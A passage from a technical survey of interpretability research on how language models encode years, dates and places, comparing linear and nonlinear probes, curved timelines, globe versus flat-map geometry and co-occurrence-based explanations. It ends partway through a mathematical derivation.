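The table gives scores at the layer 60% of the way through the model. In each pair, the first score is for the linear probe and the second is for a small neural network trained on the same vectors.

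| Dataset | Entries | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
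| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

If the release dates were spread evenly over the 70 years, the largest model's score of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about seven years. For headlines, a score of 0.746 would mean an error of about a year and a half.

The models seem to retrieve a date whether or not they are prompted for it. Asking for the release date before giving the title barely changed the scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. For headlines, the scores improved when they added a full stop and probed the vector at that token, which suggests the model gathers information about a whole sentence at its end.

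### What the nonlinear probes could have detected

The neural networks beat the linear probes in nine of the 18 comparisons and lost in the other nine. Their largest gain was 0.020 overall and 0.014 on the three sets of dates. The claim that models represent time linearly is based on how small these gains are.

As the half circle showed, a gain of 0.014 doesn't rule out an arc. The comparison does count against a curve that bends much further within one plane. On three quarters of a circle, a linear probe for evenly spaced values scores only about 0.90, which would leave a nonlinear probe 0.10 to gain. (A curve with extra bends in other dimensions could still escape detection, because a linear probe can use those bends to correct its errors.)

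The comparison is also too noisy to detect small effects. The networks had 256 hidden units, enough to reproduce any of these linear probes exactly. A network that scores lower than the linear probe, as one did by 0.097 on headlines, must therefore have been poorly fitted or have memorised its training examples. Each network had over a million weights and was trained on fewer than 40,000 examples. If fitting problems alone can lower a score by 0.097, they could easily hide a gain of 0.014 from curvature.

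### Missing decades and fewer components

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a different objection to their own result. A model might have no timeline, only a separate direction for each decade or century. A probe could then give each direction a weight equal to its date, so the ordering would come from the probe's training labels rather than from the model.

To test this, they trained probes without the historical figures who died in a given century, the works released in a given decade or the headlines from a given year, then used the probes to date the missing items. For each missing item, the proximity error is the share of items whose predicted dates are closer to its true date than its own predicted date is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out the period raised the error from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for songs, films and books, and from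 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines.

This is good evidence against entirely unrelated decade features, though Gurnee and Tegmark note that a hierarchy of overlapping periods could still produce it. It is much weaker evidence that the timeline is straight, because most of the missing blocks had training examples on both sides, and a probe can fill such a gap nearly as easily on a gentle arc as on a line. Training on dates before 1980, say, and predicting later ones would test straightness better, because a probe fitted to one end of an arc becomes increasingly inaccurate towards the other.

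When the probe's training data left out a whole type of work, either films or books, the average error rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271 in the 70B model. The predicted order still correlated well with the true order, so the probe apparently got the sequence right but shifted the dates. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute this to the types being unevenly distributed over time.

Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the leading principal components of the vectors, which reduced the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components, the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the predictions with the true order, rose much faster than $R^2$. So the leading components were enough to put the items roughly in order, but the probe needed more of them to get the actual dates right. They conclude that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe needs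 the extra weights to convert it into calendar years. An arc or an uneven scale would have this effect, since each keeps the order of dates while distorting the distances between them. But the first few components also separated the types of entity, which may account for much of the gap between the two measures.

Individual neurons are evidence that the model itself sometimes extracts time with a weighted sum. A neuron in these layers takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights resembled the probe's and found one in the 7B model whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. When they fixed its activation at different values, the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book changed.

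Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the underlying structure is a mesh of reference points at several scales rather than a single straight axis. Each date or place would be represented as a combination of the nearest points. For dates, a chain of reference points would form a path that can change direction at each point, like the overlapping features that trace Haiku's character count. A linear probe could read such a path well as long as the path kept advancing in one general direction.

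### The curve of the twentieth century in GPT-2

Modell and colleagues examined the path that the years 1900 to 1999, written as numbers, trace in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They took the vectors from Engels and colleagues, who had used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the year feature from the rest of the residual stream. Modell and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and plotted three principal components. The years formed a single curve with two ends that bent through all three dimensions.

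Scaling the points to length 1 could have produced some of this bending, but at least some of it must have been there before. If the original points lay on a straight line that missed the origin, scaling would turn the line into an arc on a sphere. That arc would be less than half a circle and would lie in a plane, whereas the GPT-2 years also curve through a third dimension.

To recover the order of the years, the researchers linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through these links from the average vector for 1900 to each point. This approximates distance along the curve, whereas a straight line would cut across the bends. The resulting order had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the true order and a Kendall correlation of 0.97, which means that about 1.5% of pairs of points were in the wrong order.

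If noise brings two distant parts of a curve close together, a single false link between them creates a shortcut that can badly distort the distances this method estimates. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. The high correlations suggest that no serious shortcut affected the results for years.

### When distance along the curve matches distance in time

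The right order doesn't guarantee the right distances. Modell and colleagues give a condition under which distance along a curve is proportional to distance between the values. They represent a quantity as a set of values with a distance $d$ between any two of them, which for years could simply be the number of years. The condition is that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on $d$, in the same way everywhere on the curve:

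$$\cos\big(v(z), v(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

Here $v(z)$ is the unit-length vector for the value $z$, and the negative slope means that similarity falls as values move apart. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and $g(0)=1$ because a vector is identical to itself. For small distances, this gives

$$\|v(z)-v(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

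Every short step therefore has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times the difference in value. Adding up the steps gives their theorem that the length of any stretch of the curve is this constant times the distance it represents.

The theorem puts no limit on how the curve bends, as long as a difference of one year has the same effect on similarity in 1910 as in 1990. If a century is spread evenly over half a circle of radius 1, each year covers $\pi/100$ of arc. The straight-line distance between the ends is 2, compared with 3.14 along the arc, so it understates the time between them.

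In GPT-2 it doesn't. When Modell and colleagues compared distance along the curve with the number of years between two points, they found no regular linear relationship, because recent years were further apart. (The plain difference works much better for the days of a single year in OpenAI's text embeddings, where the correlation is 0.97.) They then replaced each year with

$$\log(2019 - \text{year}),$$

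where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. The correlation between distances on this scale and distances along the curve was 0.99.

On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and half of the curve's length represents the years after 1970. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 in advance rather than estimating it from the vectors, so the good fit supports the general pattern more than that exact year.

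### What uneven spacing does to a linear probe

Uneven spacing can reduce a linear probe's accuracy more than curvature does. Suppose the years 1900 to 1999 lay on a straight line without noise, spaced according to this logarithm. The best linear probe would have an $R^2$ of about 0.95, compared with 0.986 for evenly spaced values on a half circle. It would predict about 1912 for 1900, 1953 for 1960 and 2016 for 1999.

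Bending the same line into a half circle would raise the score to about 0.98. The half circle gives the probe a second coordinate, which it can use to stretch the early years and compress the late ones. This is a small example of the advantage Modell and colleagues suggest for curved representations, which is that a weighted sum of their coordinates can compute more functions of a value. Here that function is the calendar year, because the model places years on a different scale.

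Plotting the probe's errors against the true year would help distinguish uneven spacing from a bend. On an evenly spaced arc, the errors mirror each other around the middle of the century. On a straight line with logarithmic spacing, the probe would place both ends too late and the middle too early.

### Events that stand for a year

Tiblias and colleagues tested different shapes for event dates with SMDS, the method they applied to calendar dates. Their prompts describe three people born on the days of notable events between 1900 and 2000, such as "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", and end with "The oldest is". No year appears in the prompt, so the model has to recall when each event happened. The label is the date of the event linked to the correct person.

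| Shape | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half circle | 2.071 | 1.985 | 1.890 | 1.871 |
| Logarithmic half circle | 2.013 | 1.921 | 1.822 | 1.819 |
| Line | 1.912 | 1.808 | 1.715 | 1.650 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.849 | 1.743 | 1.632 | 1.661 |
| Circle | 1.669 | 1.710 | 1.578 | 1.616 |

Higher scores are better, and the half circle scores highest in all four models, though its lead over the line is small. If the scores use natural logarithms, the projected distances in the 8B Llama model are typically off by about 36% for the half circle and 38% for the line.

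The choice between an arc and a line can't explain most of this mismatch. If the dates lay exactly on a half circle, the line would still score about 4.2, more than twice its actual score. The half circle may also have a built-in advantage, since it beats the line by no more than it beats a logarithmic line in the shuffled-label controls. The ranking is consistent with a curved timeline for events, but it doesn't rule out a straight one with a lot of scatter.

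A full circle fits two base models best, Llama-3.2-3B with a score of 0.879 and Gemma-2-2B with 0.842. A circle would oddly make 1900 and 2000 neighbours, and the scores are so low that these models probably have little structure for any shape to fit. The half circle again fits the base version of Qwen2.5-3B best.

Tiblias and colleagues build their logarithmic shapes by scaling the dates from 0 in 1900 to 1 in 2000 and taking the logarithm, which spreads out the early years and squeezes the recent ones together. GPT-2 spaces the years the opposite way, with the recent ones farther apart, so these shapes don't test its spacing. A half circle that uses the logarithm of years counted back from the present might fit better than any of the shapes they tried.

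### Similarity ratings centred on the present

A model's answers can also show how it spaces the years. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the experiment with "number" in place of "year". Larger models rated years far from the present as more similar than equally spaced years close to it, and future years as more similar than past ones.

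They compared the ratings with three measures of distance. The first was the difference between the logarithms of the two years. The second was the number of digits that have to change to turn one year into the other, so "1907" and "1997" are one step apart and "1999" and "2000" are four. The third took the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025, then subtracted the two logarithms if both years were on the same side of 2025 and added them if they were on opposite sides.

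For years, the measure centred on 2025 fitted best in six of the 12 models. It accounted for 63% of the variance in Qwen2.5-14B's ratings, 58% in each of the two larger Llama models and 54% in GPT-4o, but less than 4% in Qwen2.5-3B, which was also one of the six. None of the measures explained any of the variance in the two smallest Llama models. For plain numbers, the ordinary logarithmic measure fitted best in nine models. This contrast is the main evidence that the word "year" makes a model organise the same digits around a point in time.

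The contrast isn't complete, because the measure centred on 2025 also fitted GPT-4o's ratings of plain numbers best. The number ratings also don't show much about logarithmic compression, because the logarithm is almost a straight line between 1525 and 2524. The plain difference, which Li and colleagues did not include, would probably have predicted the ratings about as well. The third measure curves much more sharply near 2025, so it is a better test of uneven spacing.

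Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 because they thought a fitted value would mix time with other properties of the numbers. As a separate check, they looked for the period when each model rated neighbouring years as least similar. Five models had a fairly clear one: around 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. The reference year therefore seems to be near the present, but it differs between models.

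Some evidence of the same scale also appears inside the models. Li and colleagues identified neurons that respond much more strongly to "Year: 1907" than to "Number: 1907". These made up about 1% to 2% of the neurons in most models. In one late layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of a past year's distance from 2025 accounted for 76% of the variance in their activity. This was the best layer of the best model, so the typical fit is weaker.

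Vectors from separate text-embedding models had a similar pattern, with distant years packed together. The measure centred on 2025 fitted best in two of the three embedding models, and the digit measure fitted best in the third. Li and colleagues conclude that the uneven spacing partly reflects the training text. That would also help explain why future years are packed so closely, since few recorded events distinguish one from the next.

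The digit measure did well in the language models too, and came first in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. This is a reason to be careful about treating written years as a pure measure of time, because similar spelling can bring two years together, which can't happen with events such as the election of a pope.

### Reading the year across languages

Models also differ in how they split dates into tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has single tokens for the years that Modell and colleagues studied, but Gemma 3 splits "2034" into four digits. Gemma 3 therefore has to combine the digits before it can have a vector for the year.

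In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) compared this problem with the quality of the model's internal timeline. They collected vectors for the years 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, using three date formats, and averaged them over several contexts. They then measured how well a linear probe could read the year, and did the same for months and days. They also gave 19 models 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events.

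Models with higher probe scores tended to answer more questions correctly in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and almost absent in Hausa (0.10). The year score usually predicted accuracy better than the month or day score. In Arabic and Hausa, how badly the tokenizer broke up the dates predicted accuracy better than the probe scores did. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the results are correlational, so a straighter timeline may not be what makes a model better at date questions.

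The "temporal linearity" score measures how well a linear probe can decode the year, so it would also be high for a gentle arc. The short range of years makes bending even harder to detect, since any smooth curve looks straighter over 35 years than over a century. The vectors also have far more coordinates than there are years, so the scores are informative only if they come from years held out of the fitting.

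Bhatia and colleagues also define a "forward-in-time" direction as the average of the steps from each year to the next. The intermediate vectors cancel when the steps are added, so the average depends only on the two ends of the timeline and would be the same for a straight line, an arc or a helix with the same endpoints. Comparing each step with the average would reveal the difference. On an evenly spaced line every step would match the average, while on an arc the steps would change direction steadily from one end to the other.

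## Cities and coordinates: a flat map or a globe

A year is a single number, but locating a city on the globe takes two, latitude and longitude. Latitude ends at the poles, while longitude wraps around like the months of the year. Suva in Fiji lies near 178° east and Apia in Samoa near 172° west, so their longitudes differ numerically by 350 degrees, although the cities are only about 1,150 km apart.

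A linear probe for latitude and longitude produces a flat map with a cut down the Pacific. Suva and Apia are close together but on opposite sides of the cut, so if a model gives neighbouring cities similar vectors, the probe will misplace at least one of them, just as a probe for the day of the year fails around New Year. A flat map also distorts distances even far from the cut, because ten degrees of longitude cover about 1,110 km at the equator and half that at 60° north.

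### What a linear probe can read off a globe

Suppose a model stored every city at its true place on a globe of radius 1. A city at latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$ would have the coordinates

$$(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi).$$

A probe with two outputs can only take weighted sums of the globe's three coordinates. The resulting map looks like a transparent globe seen from far away, possibly stretched, with places on the far side overlapping those on the near side.

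A linear probe on globe coordinates recovers latitude well, because $\sin\varphi$ is nearly proportional to $\varphi$ except close to the poles. If cities are spread evenly over the whole sphere, the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of 0.99 for latitude but only 9/16, or 0.56, for longitude. Longitude is harder to recover because the coordinate that tracks it returns to zero on the far side of the globe and shrinks towards the poles.

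Real cities make the task easier because most of the Pacific is empty. If cities were spread evenly over 270 degrees of longitude and from 35° south to 60° north, longitude would score about 0.88 and the average over both coordinates would be about 0.94. Some errors would still be very large. Tokyo, at 140° east, and eastern Syria, at 40° east, are at nearly the same latitude. The sines of 140 and 40 degrees are equal, so the probe would put both places in almost the same spot.

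### The maps in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark took the places in their world dataset from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and kept those whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. It includes cities, lakes and buildings. Their US dataset adds counties, zip codes and colleges and leaves out Alaska and Hawaii. Their New York dataset consists of schools, churches, stations, public housing and similar sites.

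The New York dataset has by far the lowest probe scores, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its places are obscure. The largest model's improvement over the smaller ones is also greatest on this dataset, so they think sufficiently large models could learn detailed maps of individual cities.

Even the 70B model's score of 0.911 for the world allows large errors. If longitude alone had that score and the places covered 270 degrees evenly, the typical error would be about 23 degrees, or 1,800 km at 45° north. The score is also below 0.94, the most a perfect globe would allow, so it doesn't rule out a globe.

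The nonlinear probes give a small hint of curvature. They beat the linear probes in all three Llama-2 models on only one of the six datasets, the world set. The gains were 0.015 to 0.020, or 13% to 19% of the variance that the linear probes had missed. Curvature should matter more for the world than for the US, which spans only about a tenth of the way round the Earth and so is close to flat. If the models represented places on a perfect globe, the gain would be about 0.06, though noise and poor fitting would both reduce it. The three results are not independent, because the models come from one family and were tested on the same places.

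Some individual neurons in the 7B model respond to location, which suggests that the model itself uses weighted sums to extract location. Gurnee and Tegmark set one of these "space neurons" to zero while the model processed Wikipedia text and looked for the predictions that worsened most. Many were in descriptions of climate, just before the code for a tropical or monsoon climate. With another neuron set to zero, the worst-affected predictions included the word "Europe" in phrases about the continent's oldest cities or highest mountains. These are only the ten worst cases for each neuron, so they show what the neurons can affect but not how much the model depends on them.

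### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark repeated their missing-decade test with places, to check whether the models had a map or only a separate direction for each country. They trained probes without any places from one country, US state or New York borough, then tested them on the places they had left out.

They scored these tests by proximity error, because a 500 km miss matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia. In the table, the first figure is the error with the region in the probe's training data, and the second is the error without it. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

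| Region left out | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.068 / 0.156 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US state | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.144 / 0.189 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.319 / 0.470 | 0.262 / 0.433 |

Leaving out a country more than doubles the error, while leaving out a decade or century barely changes it. Larger models do hardly any better on the left-out countries and states. For New York, the two smaller models perform close to guessing.

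When a country or state is left out of the probe's training data, its predicted centre tends to lie in the right direction from the average of the training places, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. As with dates, a hierarchy of overlapping regions could produce the same result.

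A globe could also contribute to the pattern. A probe fitted to the middle of an arc places points near the ends too close to the middle, so it would pull countries at the edge of the map inwards. Country directions would have much the same effect, because a probe fitted without Japanese cities gives no weight to a "Japan" direction and so places those cities too close to the average. The test is therefore evidence against a probe that uses only country labels, but it doesn't distinguish a curved map from a flat map with some country labels added.

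Leaving out a whole type of place raised the error less. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for the world and from 0.173 to 0.203 for the US. The model seems to use largely the same directions for the locations of cities and lakes.

### Scoring a sphere against a flat map

Tiblias and colleagues used SMDS to compare four shapes for cities. Their prompts state where three people live and then ask who lives closest to one of them. They took the vector at the last token of that person's city and compared distances between cities on each shape:

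- On the flat map, latitude and longitude are ordinary coordinates on a plane.
- The cylinder wraps longitude around but keeps latitude straight.
- The sphere uses the straight-line distance through the globe.
- The great-circle version uses the shortest distance along the Earth's surface.

Higher scores are better. The last column shows how often the model answered the question correctly.

| Model | Sphere | Great circle | Better of flat map and cylinder | Accuracy |
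|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.285 | 2.118 | 2.071 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.135 | 1.975 | 1.906 | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 2.248 | 2.073 | 2.070 | 49.3% |

The sphere fits best in all three models, but not by much. If the scores use natural logarithms, the projected distances in the Llama model are typically off by 32% for the sphere, 35% for the great-circle version and at least 36% for the flat map and the cylinder. No arrangement of points in three dimensions can reproduce the great-circle distances exactly, which puts that version at a disadvantage.

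The sphere probably has a built-in advantage over a flat map, as a circle has over a line, because distances between random points on it vary less. They vary by 35% around their average, compared with 54% on a flat map twice as wide as it is high. By a rough calculation, vectors with no relation to geography would score about 1.4 for the sphere and 0.9 for the flat map. The same calculation gives 1.0 for a circle, close to what Tiblias and colleagues got for dates with shuffled labels. The advantage should shrink when the vectors do contain geography, but the sphere's actual lead over the flat map is only about 0.2. The shuffled-label controls were run on the datasets about time but not on the cities, so the size of the remaining advantage is unknown.

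The models also showed little sign of using the sphere to answer the question. None did much better than the 50% expected from guessing between the other two people.

Even if the sphere really does fit better, a flat map could still be linearly decodable from the same vectors, because SMDS fits a separate projection for each shape. Tiblias and colleagues plotted the flat projection for Gemma and found the continents in roughly the right relative positions. A flat projection of a pure globe would have put East Asia on top of the Middle East. The vectors therefore probably contain more than a globe, perhaps a direction whose value keeps increasing from west to east, or enough extra bends for a weighted sum to unfold the far side of the globe.

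### Does longitude wrap around?

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, asked directly whether a model captures the circular nature of longitude. They worked with the output of text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and didn't train a probe. To define an axis, they chose a few pairs of places from opposite ends of a range and added up the differences between the vectors in each pair:

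$$d = \sum_{(p,q)} (p - q)$$

They then ranked all places by the cosine similarity between their vectors and $d$. With only two pairs and one of Google's embedding models, the ranking of well-known sites had a Kendall correlation of 0.795 with true longitude and 0.615 with latitude. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu landed near their real positions, but the Statue of Liberty was far off, possibly because it has replicas around the world or because its name consists of common words.

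Feuerstein and colleagues tested for wrapping by dividing much-visited places from Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset into three ranges of longitude. The Kendall correlations were 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.848 from Tokyo to Manhattan. The last range crosses the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. They conclude that the model "may be capturing a circular representation of longitude".

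The Pacific result is stronger evidence against a straight encoding than this cautious wording suggests. On a flat map, places between Tokyo and the date line lie at the far right, and places between the date line and Manhattan lie at the far left. An axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would put the two groups in the right order but reverse the order within each group, so the correlation would be about zero at best. Even if the axis separated the two sides of the Pacific and the order within each side was random, the correlation couldn't exceed about 0.5. A correlation of 0.848 requires the vectors to contain a direction along which Los Angeles lies closer to Tokyo than New York does.

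That requires longitude to bend, but not to form a closed circle. Three stretches, each with its own direction, could form many shapes, and the test doesn't check whether they join into a loop. The texts also included country names, as in "Manhattan, United States", which may have supplied part of the order. Feuerstein and colleagues say they are still testing whether a circular projection would show the wrapping more clearly.

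### A flat world learned from descriptions

With real cities, it is hard to separate the shape of the world from the effects of the training text. Two experiments avoid this by training models on artificial worlds that are flat by construction.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed 1,024 points at random on a square map 100 km wide. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences that gave the distance and compass direction from one point to another, but no coordinates. The model learned to predict the distances between new pairs of points with an average error of 0.11%.

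A nonlinear probe on the vectors for the points' names recovered their coordinates with a mean error of 1.18 km, compared with 4.99 km for a linear probe. Overfitting by the linear probe, rather than curvature, may account for much of the difference. The linear probe was an ordinary regression with no penalty on its weights. It was trained on only about 920 points, and the model's vectors have 896 dimensions, so it could fit the training points almost exactly and still do badly on new ones. The nonlinear probe used a penalty and early stopping, which both limit overfitting.

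Xia and colleagues then trained the model on descriptions of shortest routes, such as going east along one road for 3 km and then north along another. This time they probed for the model's current position after each step. The linear probe's mean error was 18.68 km and the nonlinear probe's was 3.01 km. The linear $R^2$ was only about 0.68, compared with 0.99 for the nonlinear probe. The probes had 20,000 training routes, so overfitting can't explain this gap. (It isn't clear that both figures come from the same model. The text attributes them to one trained only on routes, but 3.01 km matches the result for one that had first learned from the descriptions. The route-only model's nonlinear error was 4.72 km, which would still leave a large gap.)

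The probed quantity changed along with the training, from the fixed location of a named point to a position that the model has to update at every step, so the map didn't necessarily become more curved. The nonlinear probe may also have computed part of the update. If the vector contains the last position, the direction of travel and the distance covered, the probe has to multiply direction by distance to get the new position, and a weighted sum can't do that.

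Another of their comparisons shows how a linear probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the map's shape. They tried to predict the distance between two points from the points' joined vectors. The linear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.20 and the nonlinear one 1.00. The limit on Wang and Chen's regression on pairs of GPT-2's position vectors applies here too. For points on a square, it is about 23% of the variance of distance, so 0.20 is close to the maximum. A strictly flat encoding would score about zero, so the vectors must also contain something like each point's distance from the centre of the map, which is a curved function of the coordinates.

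The way the model is trained also affects how well a probe can recover the map. When Xia and colleagues trained it only on questions and answers, its distance errors fell to 0.003%, but even the nonlinear probe placed points 23 km off on average. They think this is because question-and-answer training doesn't directly optimise the vectors for the points' names. Evidently, a model can answer questions about a map almost perfectly even when the map can't be read accurately from the vectors that researchers probe.

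### One world and seven tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, treated the coordinates of 5,075 real cities as points $(x, y)$ on a plane. Park trained small transformers from scratch using only a code for each city and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, including the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, the area of a triangle and whether two line segments cross.

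The shape of the encoding depended on the question the model was trained to answer. Models trained only on distances arranged the cities in threads, while those trained on angles formed a two-dimensional sheet. Training on compass directions produced separate fragments, and training on whether a city lay inside a region produced a diffuse cloud. A linear probe could still recover $x$ and $y$ from most of these models, and the resulting maps looked much more alike than the encodings. The differences reappeared when Park rotated the point clouds and viewed them from other sides. Park describes this as a reminder that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

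All of Park's models learned about the same flat world, but only some formed a sheet. This is a problem for Tiblias and colleagues' interpretation of the sphere, which is that an encoding simply takes the shape of whatever it represents. Training models on several kinds of question made their encodings more alike, even when the models had no kind of question in common. When models were trained on all seven kinds, the map was visible in a plain PCA plot. Training on ordinary text also involves predicting many different things about places, so it may have a similar effect, but the experiments used small models and artificial data.

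Park also ran a controlled version of the missing-country test. The seven-task model received further training on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. A linear probe fitted only to real cities could then place Atlantis fairly well, but only if the new training didn't include questions about distance. With distance questions, the errors were nearly ten times as large, because the new cities had ended up off the sheet that held the others. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as any other region. If Llama-2 encoded all countries on one flat sheet, its probes should likewise have coped better with the missing ones. (Atlantis does have the advantage of lying between continents and not at the edge of the map.)

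### A direct comparison

A more direct test would compare two linear probes on the same vectors. One would predict latitude and longitude. The other would predict the three coordinates of the city on a globe, after which one would scale the predicted point to length 1 and convert it to a location. Both would be scored by great-circle error,

$$e = 6371\,\arccos(u\cdot\hat u)\ \text{km},$$

where $u$ is the city's true position on a globe of radius 1 and $\hat u$ the predicted one.

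If the vectors formed a pure globe, the three-coordinate probe would be exact and the latitude–longitude probe would confuse Tokyo with Syria. If they formed a pure flat map, the latitude–longitude probe would be exact, and the three-coordinate probe would hardly ever place a city more than 90 degrees from the central meridian, because no weighted sum of latitude and longitude turns negative at both the eastern and western edges.

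SMDS is similar to this test, but it scores each shape against a different set of distances, which can give the sphere a built-in advantage. Great-circle error would measure both probes against the same distances on the ground.

With thousands of activation dimensions available, both probes might do well because the encoding curves in enough extra directions for either to fit. The best test would therefore start with the few leading principal components and add more gradually. It would also hold out whole countries and report errors near the date line separately. If the three-coordinate probe did better with few components and the latitude–longitude probe caught up as more were added, the latitude–longitude probe would be assembling the flat map from a curved encoding.

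## Why language statistics produce curves that linear probes can read

In the representations of language models that differ in size, design and training data, months form loops, years form open curves and places form something like a sheet or a globe. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other in ordinary text. For two months, years or places, this frequency depends mainly on how far apart they are in time or space. January and February occur together about as often as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both dates by the same amount leaves the frequency roughly unchanged.

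### From word counts to vectors

The proofs concern word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Methods such as word2vec give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, and learn it only from which words occur near which. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ appear within a few words of each other. Karkada and colleagues put these frequencies into a matrix with one row and one column per word:

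$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is zero if two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. If they occur together twice as often as they would by chance, the entry is 2/3, close to the natural logarithm of 2.

Word2vec's training approximately finds vectors whose inner products match this matrix. The match can't be exact because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words. The closest match uses the matrix's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Each leading eigenvector $\varphi_\mu$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$, gives word $i$ the coordinate $\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}\,\varphi_\mu(i)$.

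Karkada derived this result in earlier work with other colleagues. Before that, *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) found that word2vec's vectors agreed strongly with the leading eigenvectors of a similar matrix, in tests on artificial clusters of points and images of handwritten digits.

The 12-by-12 block of the matrix for the months is enough to find the shape they form. If the months' vectors have enough dimensions, their inner products reproduce that block. The leading eigenvectors of the centred block are then the months' principal components, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each.

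### Why the patterns are waves

Suppose a cyclic quantity has evenly spaced values $x$ on a loop from $-1$ to $1$, where the two ends are the same point. Translation symmetry means that the matrix entry for two values is some function $C$ of the distance between them. Now multiply the matrix by a wave $\cos kx$ that completes a whole number of cycles around the loop. At the value $x$, the result is a sum over all offsets $u$ to other values:

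$$\sum_u C(|u|)\cos k(x+u) = \cos kx\sum_u C(|u|)\cos ku \;-\; \sin kx\sum_u C(|u|)\sin ku$$

The last sum is zero because the terms for equal steps forward and back cancel. This leaves the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue. The waves therefore come in pairs with equal variance, and each pair traces a circle.

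This holds for any function $C$, which determines only the size of each circle. To measure $C$, Karkada and colleagues counted words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. For months, the entries fall off roughly exponentially with distance:

$$C(d) = e^{-d/\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly the association fades. On a loop one also adds the contributions of further laps, since "January" near "April" may mean the previous January or the next one. For many closely spaced values, the variance of each wave is then proportional to

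$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}, \qquad k_n = \pi n,$$

where $n$ is the number of cycles around the loop.

With $\sigma = 1$, the slowest pair of waves accounts for 59% of the variance, the next pair for 16% and the one after that for 7%. (For only 12 values, the exact formula gives 61%, 17% and 9%.) Faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so a plot of the first two components shows only the slowest pair, which traces a circle. The third component comes from the next pair, so it rises and falls twice per lap, with an amplitude of about half the circle's radius. This bends the circle into a saddle, like the loops that Modell and colleagues found for months and weekdays in Mistral.

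Years have two ends, and the waves that fit an open range don't complete whole cycles. For the same exponential $C$, the patterns are $\sin kx$ with $\tan k = -\sigma k$, and $\cos kx$ minus its mean with

$$\tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2}.$$

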